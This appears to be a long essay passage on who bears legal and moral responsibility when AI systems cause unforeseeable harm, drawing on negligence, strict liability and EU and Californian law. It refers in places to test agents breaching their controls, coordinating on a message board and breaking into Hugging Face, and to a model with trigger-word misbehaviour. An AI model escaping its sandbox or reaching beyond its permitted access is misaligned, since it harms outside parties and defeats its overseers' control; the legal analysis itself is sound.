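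Even if nobody is to blame for a harm, somebody may still have a duty to help the victims. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish several meanings of "responsible", including causing a harm, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable and being morally responsible. They point out that someone can cause a harm without being to blame for it.

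Kiener borrows an argument from the legal philosopher John Gardner. Suppose you have good reason to take your children to the beach today, but you can't. You still have that reason, and it now supports doing the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. Similarly, a developer has good reason not to injure people, and if she injures someone despite taking every care, she still has a reason to repair what she can.

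The philosopher John Danaher thinks a responsibility gap can sometimes be good. His example, reported in the Irish Times, is doctors who had to decide which Covid patients would get ventilators. If a machine decided, no doctor would have to carry the moral stain of choosing who might die. Matthias disagrees, because the machine's choice would still depend on somebody's values, which would be harder to see. Even if Danaher is right, his argument applies only when every option is terrible, which is rarely the case for a company deciding whether to test a model for another month.

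### Accidents as a reason to stop

The American sociologist Charles Perrow also believed that some accidents were inevitable, but he didn't treat this as an excuse. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly and rigidly that nobody has time to intervene. When a system has both features, small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

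Perrow's best-known example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A control-room light suggested the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other readings suggested there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply just when the reactor needed it. Many people blamed them, but Perrow thought nobody could have made sense of those signals in time. He also warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts that interact.

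Perrow therefore accepted something very like step 1 and concluded that people should think harder about which technologies to use. He weighed each one's potential for catastrophe against its benefits and the difficulty of doing without it. He wanted societies to give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power, put stricter limits on genetic engineering and some shipping, and keep air travel and chemical plants while making them safer.

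Many people reject his verdict on nuclear power, which has killed far fewer people than coal per unit of electricity. But they can agree with him that nuclear accidents are inevitable and disagree only about how bad they are and what would replace the power stations. The inevitability of accidents therefore doesn't settle whether to abandon nuclear power. We also can't assume, as Matthias did about learning machines, that people will never give up a useful technology. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023.

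The OpenAI incident had both of Perrow's features, because nobody had planned for the agents' message board and the attack on Hugging Face was over before the company noticed. Developers can loosen the coupling, for instance by requiring a person's approval before an agent does anything risky. If a surprise could be catastrophic and no such measure would contain it, Perrow's reasoning favours not building the system at all. A developer therefore has more reason for restraint as she becomes more confident that surprises are unavoidable.

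### Who may accept the risk?

Perrow thought the question was ultimately about power, because a few people could impose risks on everyone else for their own benefit. Altman revived this question in October 2026, when he told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman said he wouldn't trade those benefits for a world without major hacks, misuse or scams, because he expects AI to do far more good than harm. He also thinks that restricting AI too severely would deprive people of power over their own future. But he would accept only "bounded risks" and "risks that we understand", and would reject catastrophic ones. *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he counts a serious loss of control to AI as catastrophic.

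Altman is offering a justification, which means admitting that he knew about the risk and claiming that it was worth taking. A developer who says "I couldn't have known" is offering an excuse. It is hard to offer both, since someone who has told the public to expect hacks can't later claim that nobody could have foreseen one.

Altman's standard also conflicts with the inevitability claim. If scaling inevitably produces behaviour nobody can foresee, some of its risks are not ones that "we understand". Those risks might still be limited, since an agent with no way onto the internet can do only so much damage whatever it tries. But this depends on the barriers holding, and OpenAI's failed in July.

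Even if Altman is right about the total benefits, it matters who gets them and who bears the harm. Suppose a new model is worth $100 to each of a million users, and causes 100 people to lose $100,000 each. The benefits are ten times the losses. If the 100 victims are users, and nobody knows in advance which ones, each user gets $100 and takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100,000, an average loss of $10. Many people would reasonably accept that. If the victims have never used the model, they bear the risk and get nothing for it. The company could charge each user $10 and pay the victims back in full, but this wouldn't work if the victims had died.

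In one of Matthias's examples, the people at risk are similar to users. A program screens for lung cancer in places without a specialist, and it sometimes wrongly identifies healthy people as ill. He says that society accepts this risk because the benefits seem greater, and the patients who risk a false alarm also gain from the test. Hugging Face, by contrast, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's security tests and gained nothing from them.

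Altman's critics objected mainly to who was making the decision. Sunil quotes Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who rejected the idea that "a handful of tech oligarchs" should decide for everyone else. Florida had just asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Altman could reply that he was asking the world to accept the risk, not accepting it for them. In August he had said that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", SiliconANGLE reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). But people can't control a risk if they learn about it only after a company has taken it.

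A legislature or regulator would have more right to accept such risks, because the people who bear them can make their case to it and vote to change it. When Altman spoke, the US Congress had not passed an AI law, and the industry had just signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. Amodei had proposed a regulator like the one for aviation, with the power to block or reverse a model's release.

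Developers would still have duties even if the law accepted the risk. A country that allows cars accepts that careful drivers will sometimes kill people, but it still punishes careless ones. Similarly, if the public decided to accept some surprises in exchange for AI, it would be accepting only the harm that remains after proper care. A developer who ignored a warning would be as much to blame as before.

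## Is "no one could have foreseen it" a defence in negligence law?

People seeking compensation for harm caused by an AI system need a legal claim. In Britain, the United States and other countries whose law grew out of English law, the most widely available claim is negligence, which means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. A developer can defeat it by showing that the harm was unforeseeable, so she could use the idea that scaling makes surprises unavoidable to avoid paying compensation. Companies already argue something similar, often claiming that they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision (Lior, 2024, *Holding AI Accountable*).

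The legal test is foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated that kind of harm at the time. Proving that she didn't foresee the harm doesn't help a developer if a more careful developer would have, but she doesn't have to prove that no method could have predicted it.

### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claim has four parts.

1. **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant reasonable care.
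2. **Breach.** The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have.
3. **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, and it isn't too remote from it.
4. **Damage.** The claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises, such as an injury.

Courts consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty of care, how much care was enough, and how far liability extends. It affects how much care is enough because nobody can take precautions against a danger they have no reason to expect.

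The best-known American case on foreseeability, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), shows how hard it is to separate duty from causation. A railway guard accidentally made a passenger drop a package of fireworks. They exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. The majority held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen any danger to her. The dissenting judge thought that everyone owes care to everyone else, and that a jury should decide whether her injury was too remote. Treating foreseeability as a question of duty matters because in the United States a judge decides whether there was a duty and can end the case there, while a jury usually decides the rest.

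### Burning oil and an exploding lamp

One of the leading British decisions on how far negligence liability reaches concerns a fire in Sydney Harbour. In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* leaked furnace oil, which drifted to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire and burned the wharf down. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water, though they could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf, as it did. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australia, held that the foreseeable fouling did not make them liable for the fire, because a fire is a different kind of harm.

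In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, and a lamp fell down the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, badly burning one of the boys. The House of Lords held the defendant liable even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion, because it was foreseeable that a child might be burned by a paraffin lamp. The kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact way it happens need not be.

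American courts apply a similar rule, and can find harm foreseeable even when it happens in an unusual way. In a New York case from 1938, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone. The stone fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

The distinction between the kind of harm and the way it happens is often unclear. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a lid fell into a vat of extremely hot liquid in a factory. The splash hurt nobody, but a minute or two later the lid reacted with the heat and the liquid erupted, burning a worker. The employer could have foreseen burns from a splash but not from an eruption, so the worker lost. If the court had described the harm as "burns from hot liquid", he would presumably have won, as the boy in Edinburgh did.

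### A familiar harm by a new route

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) imagines an AI agent that controls a home's appliances. While the resident is asleep, the agent turns on the electric stove, which sets fire to something nearby and burns her. If the agent did this because it misread a calendar entry about a baking competition, her lawyer and the developer's lawyer could describe the accident very differently.

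| Description of the harm | Could a careful developer have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| The agent injures somebody | Yes |
| The agent switches on an appliance at the wrong time and starts a fire | Yes |
| The agent starts a fire because it takes a calendar entry for an instruction | Perhaps |
| The agent starts a fire at 3 a.m. because of an entry about a baking competition | No |

The developer wants the court to use the last description, because every accident is unforeseeable if you describe it in enough detail. *Hughes* is a strong argument against her. The resident was burned by a stove, which is the kind of injury people expect when a stove comes on unattended. The calendar entry is only how it happened.

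The broadest description of the harm isn't always right either. In a stock example among lawyers, a man hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. He was careless because the child might shoot someone, but her injury came from the gun's weight. A court should describe the harm in terms of the risk that made the defendant's conduct careless. Letting an agent control a stove without safeguards is careless because the agent might start a fire, so a fire counts as foreseeable, whatever made the agent turn the stove on.

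This works less well when the danger was only vaguely known. OpenAI had listed unauthorised network activity among the risks its controls were meant to prevent, which is broad enough to cover the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI might argue that it had been guarding against a single agent straying onto the internet, and that a joint attack by hundreds of agents is a different kind of harm, like the eruption in *Doughty*. Hugging Face would reply that the number of agents doesn't change the kind of harm. Hugging Face's argument seems better, but *Doughty* shows that a court might not accept it.

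### The price of a precaution

Even if a harm is foreseeable, the developer has to pay for it only if she failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

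Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would prevent a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $5 billion loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so the developer should buy the safeguard. The same is true at any probability above 1 in 2,500, where the expected loss equals the cost. If the safeguard would stop only some of these accidents, the developer should count only the loss it would prevent. A safeguard that stops half of them is worth $2.5 million, which is still more than it costs.

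A defendant who says the harm was unforeseeable is in effect claiming that P is zero. If P is zero, she doesn't have to take any precaution, however cheap the precaution or terrible the harm. But to justify not buying the $2 million safeguard, she only has to show that the probability was below 1 in 2,500. Arguing that a harm was very unlikely is therefore a different defence from arguing that it was unforeseeable, and an unlikely harm can still justify an expensive precaution if the loss is large enough.

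The owners of two ships damaged in the *Wagon Mound* fire brought a second case, with more evidence that a ship's engineer should have known the oil might burn. The wharf's owner had little reason to argue this in the first case, since its own welders had carried on working above the oil. In 1966 the Privy Council decided that there had been a small but real risk of fire and that stopping the leak would have cost nothing, so the *Wagon Mound*'s operators were liable. It had found the same fire unforeseeable in 1961 because the evidence in that case was different.

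Setting P at zero is especially awkward for an industry whose leaders, like Altman, talk publicly about the harm they expect. Their forecasts are a reason to put P above zero, though a company can fairly object that a forecast about the whole industry doesn't show what its own model will do. If one $5 billion incident a year is certain and 200 models are equally likely to cause it, each has a 1 in 200 chance of doing so, for an expected loss of $25 million a year. A $2 million safeguard is then worth buying even if it would prevent only one in ten such incidents.

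A claimant would still need a statement she can use as evidence. The unnamed insiders in Curi's report wouldn't help her much. Written statements by a company's own staff about its system would be far better evidence.

How broadly a court describes the harm also affects the result of the formula. Suppose an agent could cause a $5 billion loss in 100 different ways, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The expected loss from each is only $50,000, so a $2 million safeguard against just one would cost more than it saves. But a monitoring system that catches all 100 at the same price would prevent an expected loss of $5 million. A developer who considers only the route the agent took will make the monitoring look unnecessary.

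Courts seldom have numbers like these, and juries mostly hear about the "reasonable person" instead. Some scholars also object to weighing injuries against costs at all. Abungu cites the law professor Gregory Keating, who argues that avoiding physical harm should take priority over providing benefits, so the law should sometimes require precautions that cost more than the formula would justify.

### Unpredictability as a choice

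Many legal scholars worry that modern AI breaks the foreseeability test. Abungu quotes one of them, Yavar Bathaee, who asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do if its own builders can't. Abungu replies that opacity and unpredictability result from what he calls abstraction choices, so they aren't inherent in advanced AI.

Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let AI developers use unpredictability as a defence, because they accept it in exchange for performance. Engineers abstract when they specify what goes into a component and what should come out, and ignore everything else. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and ignores where the beans come from. Abungu argues that AI developers abstract away the reasoning itself. They specify a goal, such as a high reward in training, and let the training find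 whatever method achieves it. They could use simpler designs that people can follow step by step, such as decision trees, but these perform worse.

The weak point in Abungu's argument is that nobody knows how to make a decision tree that can hold a conversation or write a large program. For many products, the developer has to choose between an unpredictable system and no system. Abungu might say that this is still a choice, but then his argument is about whether to build such systems, not how to design them.

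A claimant would have a stronger argument if he relied on how much developers choose to find out. They decide how many small models to train before a large one, how long to test it, and whether anyone reads the alerts. Van Adrichem and colleagues made their forecasts much more accurate by giving small models hints, though the large models remained just as opaque. So part of the unpredictability depends on how hard the developer looked, and she can't blame the technology for that part.

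Another defence developers might raise, that everyone in the industry builds AI this way, is risky. In 1932 an American court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though most tugs didn't carry them. Following industry custom may therefore not be enough to avoid liability. Courts also generally treat ignoring an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to an article on the legal site Lawfare.

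### Getting past the judge

Abungu's main proposal would change how some American states decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care. He would leave the law alone in states such as Oregon, which more or less presume the duty. States such as Iowa presume it unless there is a strong public policy reason against it, and he would have them accept such a reason only in extraordinary cases, such as a threat to national security. He wants the largest change in states such as New York, where judges look closely at the facts of each case before they find a duty.

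Abungu gives the example of an agent that schedules hospital operations and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In a state that follows New York's approach, the developer could argue that the error came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, which no reasonable developer could have anticipated. A judge might agree and dismiss the case before a jury hears it. Under Abungu's rule, the judge would ask only whether somebody suffered a personal injury because of the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent. The patient's death would meet that test, so the case would continue.

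The family could still lose. A jury would have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care and whether the death was too remote from her carelessness. Abungu thinks the existing rules on both are fair to each side. But he accepts that a claim can fail at the causation stage because the harm happened through an unexpected chain of events. The developer could therefore give the jury the same argument about a strange interaction that she would have given the judge.

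The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a remedy for this, which Abungu broadly supports. Courts would hold a developer liable if she could have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. This is close to the rule in *Hughes*, so it would mostly require judges to explain that rule clearly to juries. Negligence law may still not be enough. Weil (2026) argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that US law needs further changes to make companies answer for what their systems do.

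Abungu's rule also covers only personal injury, so it would not help the victims of most of the 2026 incidents. It would help the resident with the stove, but not Hugging Face, whose losses were financial.

### Who could have looked?

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people can predict each other because they have similar bodies and basic experiences, and often a shared culture. An AI system can sound like a person without having any of these, so our guesses about it go wrong, and we tend to believe it when we shouldn't. Rane concludes that ordinary users shouldn't have to foresee harmful AI behaviour. The developer could foresee much more of it with enough time and money, but has the least incentive to try.

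A thorough test costs money and may delay the release. If it finds a fault, the developer has to fix it or risk leaving a record that she knew about it. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, warns that fear of being sued can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies on them to find those risks.

In theory, negligence law already addresses this defence, because developers are liable for what they should have known as well as what they knew. But the claimant has to prove what a proper test would have found, and if nobody ran one, there is no result to show the jury. A test like the one Anthropic later built from the Mythos 5 incident would provide the kind of evidence a claimant needs, but claimants could seldom produce it without access to the model.

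Rane would give claimants some help by having courts start from two presumptions. One is that AI behaviour is fundamentally different from human behaviour and harder to predict. The other is that nobody should use AI for decisions that have a significant chance of harming people. A developer could rebut them in several ways:

- publishing an analysis of the full range of the model's behaviour
- having independent testers try it on a representative sample of its real uses
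- releasing data and code so that others can check the results
- requiring a review before anyone uses an approved model for something new

Courts would also ask whether unpredictable behaviour could cause serious harm in the particular use, and whether a person could override the system.

Rane argues that presuming AI is unpredictable puts the burden on developers, even though it may seem to favour them. Unlike their customers, developers know to expect unexpected behaviour, and they can do something about it. Rane's scheme would also give developers more reason to test their systems. At present, looking for faults mainly creates evidence against them, but under the scheme it would also help build their defence.

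Some of the conditions are too demanding if courts take them literally. Nobody can describe the full range of a large model's behaviour, and even a long run of clean tests can't rule out rare failures. A court would have to accept a reasonable range of tests, so it would still have to decide how much care is enough. The second presumption would also count against an agent that prevents more deaths than it causes, unless evidence of the agent's benefits could rebut it.

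### Liability without fault by another name

The main objection to defining foreseeability broadly is that developers could have to pay when they have done nothing wrong. Any ladder or kettle could hurt somebody if it malfunctions. If foreseeability requires only that, it excludes almost nothing, and negligence starts to look like strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, whom Abungu discusses, argue that a duty to prevent even unforeseeable injuries is unreasonably burdensome. They add that such a duty wouldn't make anyone more careful, because people can't guard against what they can't foresee.

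Abungu answers that he only moves the question of foreseeability from the judge to the jury. That is correct but incomplete. Suppose a developer has bought every safeguard worth its cost, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 billion loss remains. The only further safeguard costs $3 million, which is more than the $500,000 expected loss. If the loss happens, it was foreseeable, because she had estimated its probability, but she wasn't negligent. A broad view of foreseeability doesn't make her liable as long as courts apply the breach requirement rigorously.

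A careful developer might still lose at trial, because a jury that has just heard about a death may find it hard to believe that the developer took reasonable care. American courts tell juries to consider what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, but this instruction may not overcome hindsight bias. Judges would also dismiss fewer cases, and some careful developers would pay to settle them because a trial costs more.

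Esper and Keating also argue that liability for the unforeseeable can't make anyone more careful. This argument is weaker for AI, because precautions such as a limited release can reduce the harm even from faults nobody foresaw. But negligence also has a limit for victims, who get nothing in the example of the $3 million safeguard. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't remove the danger that agents pose to outsiders.

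### What courts have decided so far

In October 2026 legal scholars told The New York Times that applying existing law to rogue AI "could be messy". Experts thought some cases would be clear, such as when a company's executives understood the predicted risks of their models (*AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, reprinted in Malaysia by The Star, 2026). Chesterman similarly thinks the law can handle many of the mistakes agents make, but that cases get harder when people lose control of the agents (*They can book trips and manage work projects*, 2026). The question has become more urgent because the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026).

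The largest verdict so far, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, wasn't about negligence. In 2019 a Florida driver using Tesla's Autopilot dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring her companion. Tesla argued that the driver should have been watching the road. In August 2025 a federal jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

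Rane writes that the jury found Tesla's argument unconvincing. But the jury put 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla, so it seems to have accepted a good part of the argument. The claimants sued under product liability law, which concerns whether a product was defective or lacked proper warnings. The accident also involved little that was new. Tesla knew Autopilot could miss things, so it told drivers to pay attention, and anyone could foresee that some wouldn't. The verdict is therefore a poor guide to what a jury would do if the software itself did something nobody had seen before.

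In June 2026, a German court rejected a similar attempt to shift the blame to users. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, although Google argued that users could check them and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, so this wasn't a negligence ruling either.

A 2024 decision by a tribunal in British Columbia did depend on reasonable care, in a dispute over a few hundred dollars. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because the chatbot on its website had misled a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal disagreed. Nobody needed to argue about foreseeability, since it is unsurprising for a chatbot to give wrong information.

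More serious cases are pending. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counted a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI in August, with allegations including wrongful death and mental distress. The Washington Post's *Who takes responsibility for AI?* reported earlier in the year that no case over harm from chatbots had gone to trial, though juries in California and New Mexico had recently found against technology companies over other harms, such as addiction to social media.

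Courts are further from ruling on break-ins by AI agents. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* lists possible claimants, including the company whose defences failed, its customers and its shareholders. But Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) called the question of responsibility legally untested in August, and reported that the head of Hugging Face did not then plan to sue.

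If somebody sues over such a break-in, the company's internal records will probably matter more than any theory about whether AI is predictable. The leaders who restarted OpenAI's tests hadn't heard what other staff knew about the message board, but that may not help OpenAI much in court, because judges usually treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company.

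## Should developers pay for harms that no one could foresee?

Under negligence law, a developer who took reasonable care pays nothing, even if her model kills someone. Under strict liability, the main alternative, she would have to pay anyway. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger that hurts someone. In many places its owner must pay, whatever precautions the owner took. Kahn wrote in Fortune in October that the idea was gaining support after AI agents went rogue that year, and after reports that top AI executives think a major incident is inevitable.

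Most legal systems already impose strict liability for some dangerous activities and for defective products. Someone harmed by a dangerous activity mainly has to show that it caused the harm, while someone harmed by a product also has to show that the product was defective.

### When care is not enough

In England the rule for dangerous activities goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. The water broke through old mine shafts underneath and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords made him pay because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped.

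American courts apply a similar rule to activities such as blasting. The *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law that many American judges follow, limits the rule to activities that are not in common use and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that courts should apply the rule to advanced AI, because nobody can fully remove the risk it poses to digital infrastructure.

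A developer who argues in court that even the best care can't prevent unpredictable behaviour may show that she wasn't negligent. But the same argument can hurt her, because a risk that remains when everyone takes care is a classic reason for making people pay for harm they cause without fault.

A developer could instead argue against strict liability by saying that care would have prevented the harm. This argument worked in a 1990 case about a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to the chemical's maker because care could have prevented the leak and negligence law was adequate for such accidents. But making this argument could expose the developer to a negligence claim.

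A developer may not have to pay under either rule if nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from a tannery had seeped through the ground into a borehole that supplied drinking water. The House of Lords held that the tannery didn't have to pay, because nobody could have foreseen this when the spills happened. In 1954 a court in the state of Washington ruled against a mink farmer after blasting more than two miles away had frightened his mink and the mothers had killed their young. He lost because blasting is considered dangerous for its flying rocks and shaking ground, not for frightening mink.

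These rules therefore cover much better the harm that nobody could have prevented than the harm that nobody could have imagined. Since the incidents of 2026, a break-in by an agent clearly belongs to the first group. But the victim's claim might still fail the other conditions. Stolen data isn't obviously physical harm, and although few companies train frontier models, many people use them.

### How carefully, and how much

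The economist Steven Shavell gave the best-known economic argument for strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Negligence law influences how carefully people do something, but strict liability also influences how much of it they do.

Suppose a developer runs security tests in which agents might escape. Reasonable care costs $2 million per test and still leaves outsiders facing an expected $3 million in harm. Any further precaution would cost more than the harm it would prevent. The first test of the year is worth $10 million to her, the second $7 million, the third $4 million, the fourth $2.5 million and the fifth $1 million.

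Under negligence, the developer pays $2 million per test for care but nothing for the remaining harm, so she runs the four tests worth more than $2 million. Together they are worth $23.5 million and cost $20 million in care and harm, for a total gain of $3.5 million. Under strict liability she also pays for the harm, so each test costs her $5 million and she runs only two. These are worth $17 million and cost $10 million, for a total gain of $7 million, twice as much as under negligence.

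More generally, let x be the cost of care per test and h(x) the expected harm that remains. Under both negligence and strict liability, she does best to choose the x that minimises x + h(x), provided courts set the standard of reasonable care at that level. She then keeps running tests until the next one is worth less than x under negligence, or less than x + h(x) under strict liability. A court could in theory call the third and fourth tests negligent, but it would have to know what each was worth to her, and judges usually consider how someone ran a test rather than whether she ran too many.

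If every new model brings some risk of a surprise that care can't remove, the number of surprises depends on how many models developers train and release. Negligence law gives developers little reason to train fewer models.

Strict liability can influence a developer even when the harm is unforeseen, because she can make a rough estimate of h(x) without knowing what will go wrong. If her last ten releases led to three unforeseen incidents that cost outsiders $20 million each, she might expect about $6 million of such harm from the next one. The estimate could be far too low if the next model can do much more damage, but it is better than assuming zero. Strict liability also gives her a better reason to look for faults. She will have to pay for the harm whether or not she looked, so finding a fault before release saves her money.

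Shavell's argument is strongest when the victims are strangers, as Hugging Face was to OpenAI's agents. Customers who know how risky a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, so its maker has a reason to limit the danger even without liability. Strict liability can also make potential victims less careful, because a business that expects full compensation has less reason to hesitate before giving an agent access to all its records.

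### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules on 9 December 2026, though the old rules still cover products already on the market by then. Under the directive, a maker must pay if a defective product injures someone, however careful the maker was. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the law requires or people can rightly expect.

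The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly treats software as a product. Its recitals explain the rules and help courts interpret them, but aren't binding on their own. According to the recitals, software includes AI systems, their developers count as manufacturers, and it makes no difference whether a program runs on the customer's device or in the cloud.

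Information is not a product, however, and this could complicate claims over chatbots' advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case against an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and hurt her foot. The court held that wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would probably cite this case, and the victim would reply that the defect is in the software that produced the advice.

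The directive also covers systems that keep learning. A maker can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software the maker still controls. Being able to send updates counts as control. The recitals extend this exception to machine-learning algorithms, and say that a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should stay liable for the harm it causes.

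The maker of Matthias's lift would therefore lose his main argument, that the lift had changed its own settings since he installed it. He still wouldn't have to pay the executive who missed a meeting, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. It covers death, injury (including psychological injury), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. Only people can claim compensation, so Hugging Face, as a company, couldn't.

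For those who can claim, proof is easier than in negligence. Once the victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to hand over evidence, and must presume a defect if she refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect was likely, and the developer can then try to prove otherwise. Under the recitals, she also can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Telling the public to expect some bad things would presumably help her even less.

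Developers also aren't liable under the directive for products they haven't put on the market or into service, so the directive may not cover harm from many tests. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the recent incidents have revived the debate about who should pay for harm, including harm during testing.

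### A defect that nobody could have discovered

The directive's closest equivalent to "no one could have foreseen it" is a defence based on the state of knowledge. A developer doesn't have to pay if she proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The recitals refer to the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what she knew, and to the whole period in which the product is under her control. If researchers publish in March a way to find a fault, and she can still update the model, the defence probably won't work for an injury in June.

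Discovering a defect is also different from predicting it. The hostility of Betley's model was hard to predict but easy to discover, so the defence would fail for that model. The defence might work for a model that misbehaves only when a request contains a rare combination of words, if no known search method would have found that combination.

In 2001 an English court decided, under the 1985 rules, whether the defence covers a known risk that the maker can't detect in a particular item. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood services had known that some blood carried hepatitis, but for part of the period they had no way to tell which bags did. The judge rejected their defence because it protects makers only against unknown risks. On this reasoning, it wouldn't protect a developer whose model invents a fact about a drug and injures a patient, because she knows that some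 of the model's answers will be false, even though she can't tell which.

The right outcome is less clear if she knew only that something new would go wrong, whereas the blood services knew which disease to worry about. A court could decide that the defect was "unexpected behaviour" in general, which every developer knows about, but then almost nobody who makes AI could use the defence. The recital about unexpected behaviour supports this reading, but it can't cancel a defence that the directive itself grants. So she can probably still use the defence for a completely new kind of fault.

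The claim that unpredictable behaviour is unavoidable would do little to help a developer, because it doesn't show that nobody could have discovered the particular fault that caused the harm. If an expert finds that fault afterwards with a method that already existed, the developer's defence will probably fail.

Some countries don't allow the defence, or allow it only for some products. Under the 1985 rules, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products made from the human body. Countries may keep such exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new ones for specific types of product if the public interest justifies it. A country could therefore exclude the defence for AI agents but keep it for other software.

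### Blaming the AI or the user

California has taken a narrower approach. Since January 2026, AB 316 (section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously.

The law expressly allows other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on these defences. A developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do, but can't argue that the AI is to blame instead of the developer. She might use much the same evidence for both arguments, such as records showing that an agent found its own way into a system. A judge would have to let the jury use this evidence to decide whether the harm was foreseeable, but not to blame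 the agent instead of its maker. The ban, which the law firm Baker Botts calls "narrow but targeted", doesn't make anyone liable without fault.

Google offered a different excuse in the German case LG München I (2026), arguing that users could check its AI search summaries for themselves. The summaries had linked two publishers to subscription scams, although none of the websites listed as sources said this about them. In a judgment dated 28 May, a regional court in Munich rejected Google's argument because being able to check a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. The court added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check them.

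The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* highlights another of the court's reasons: no website had made the false claims, so if Google were not liable, the victims would have nobody to hold responsible.

This is a limited form of liability without fault. The court ordered Google to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but did not award the publishers compensation, which generally requires intent or carelessness under German law. The publishers had complained to Google in February, so the court didn't have to decide what Google owes someone before anybody has noticed the mistake. The order is interim, and Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google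 liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026).

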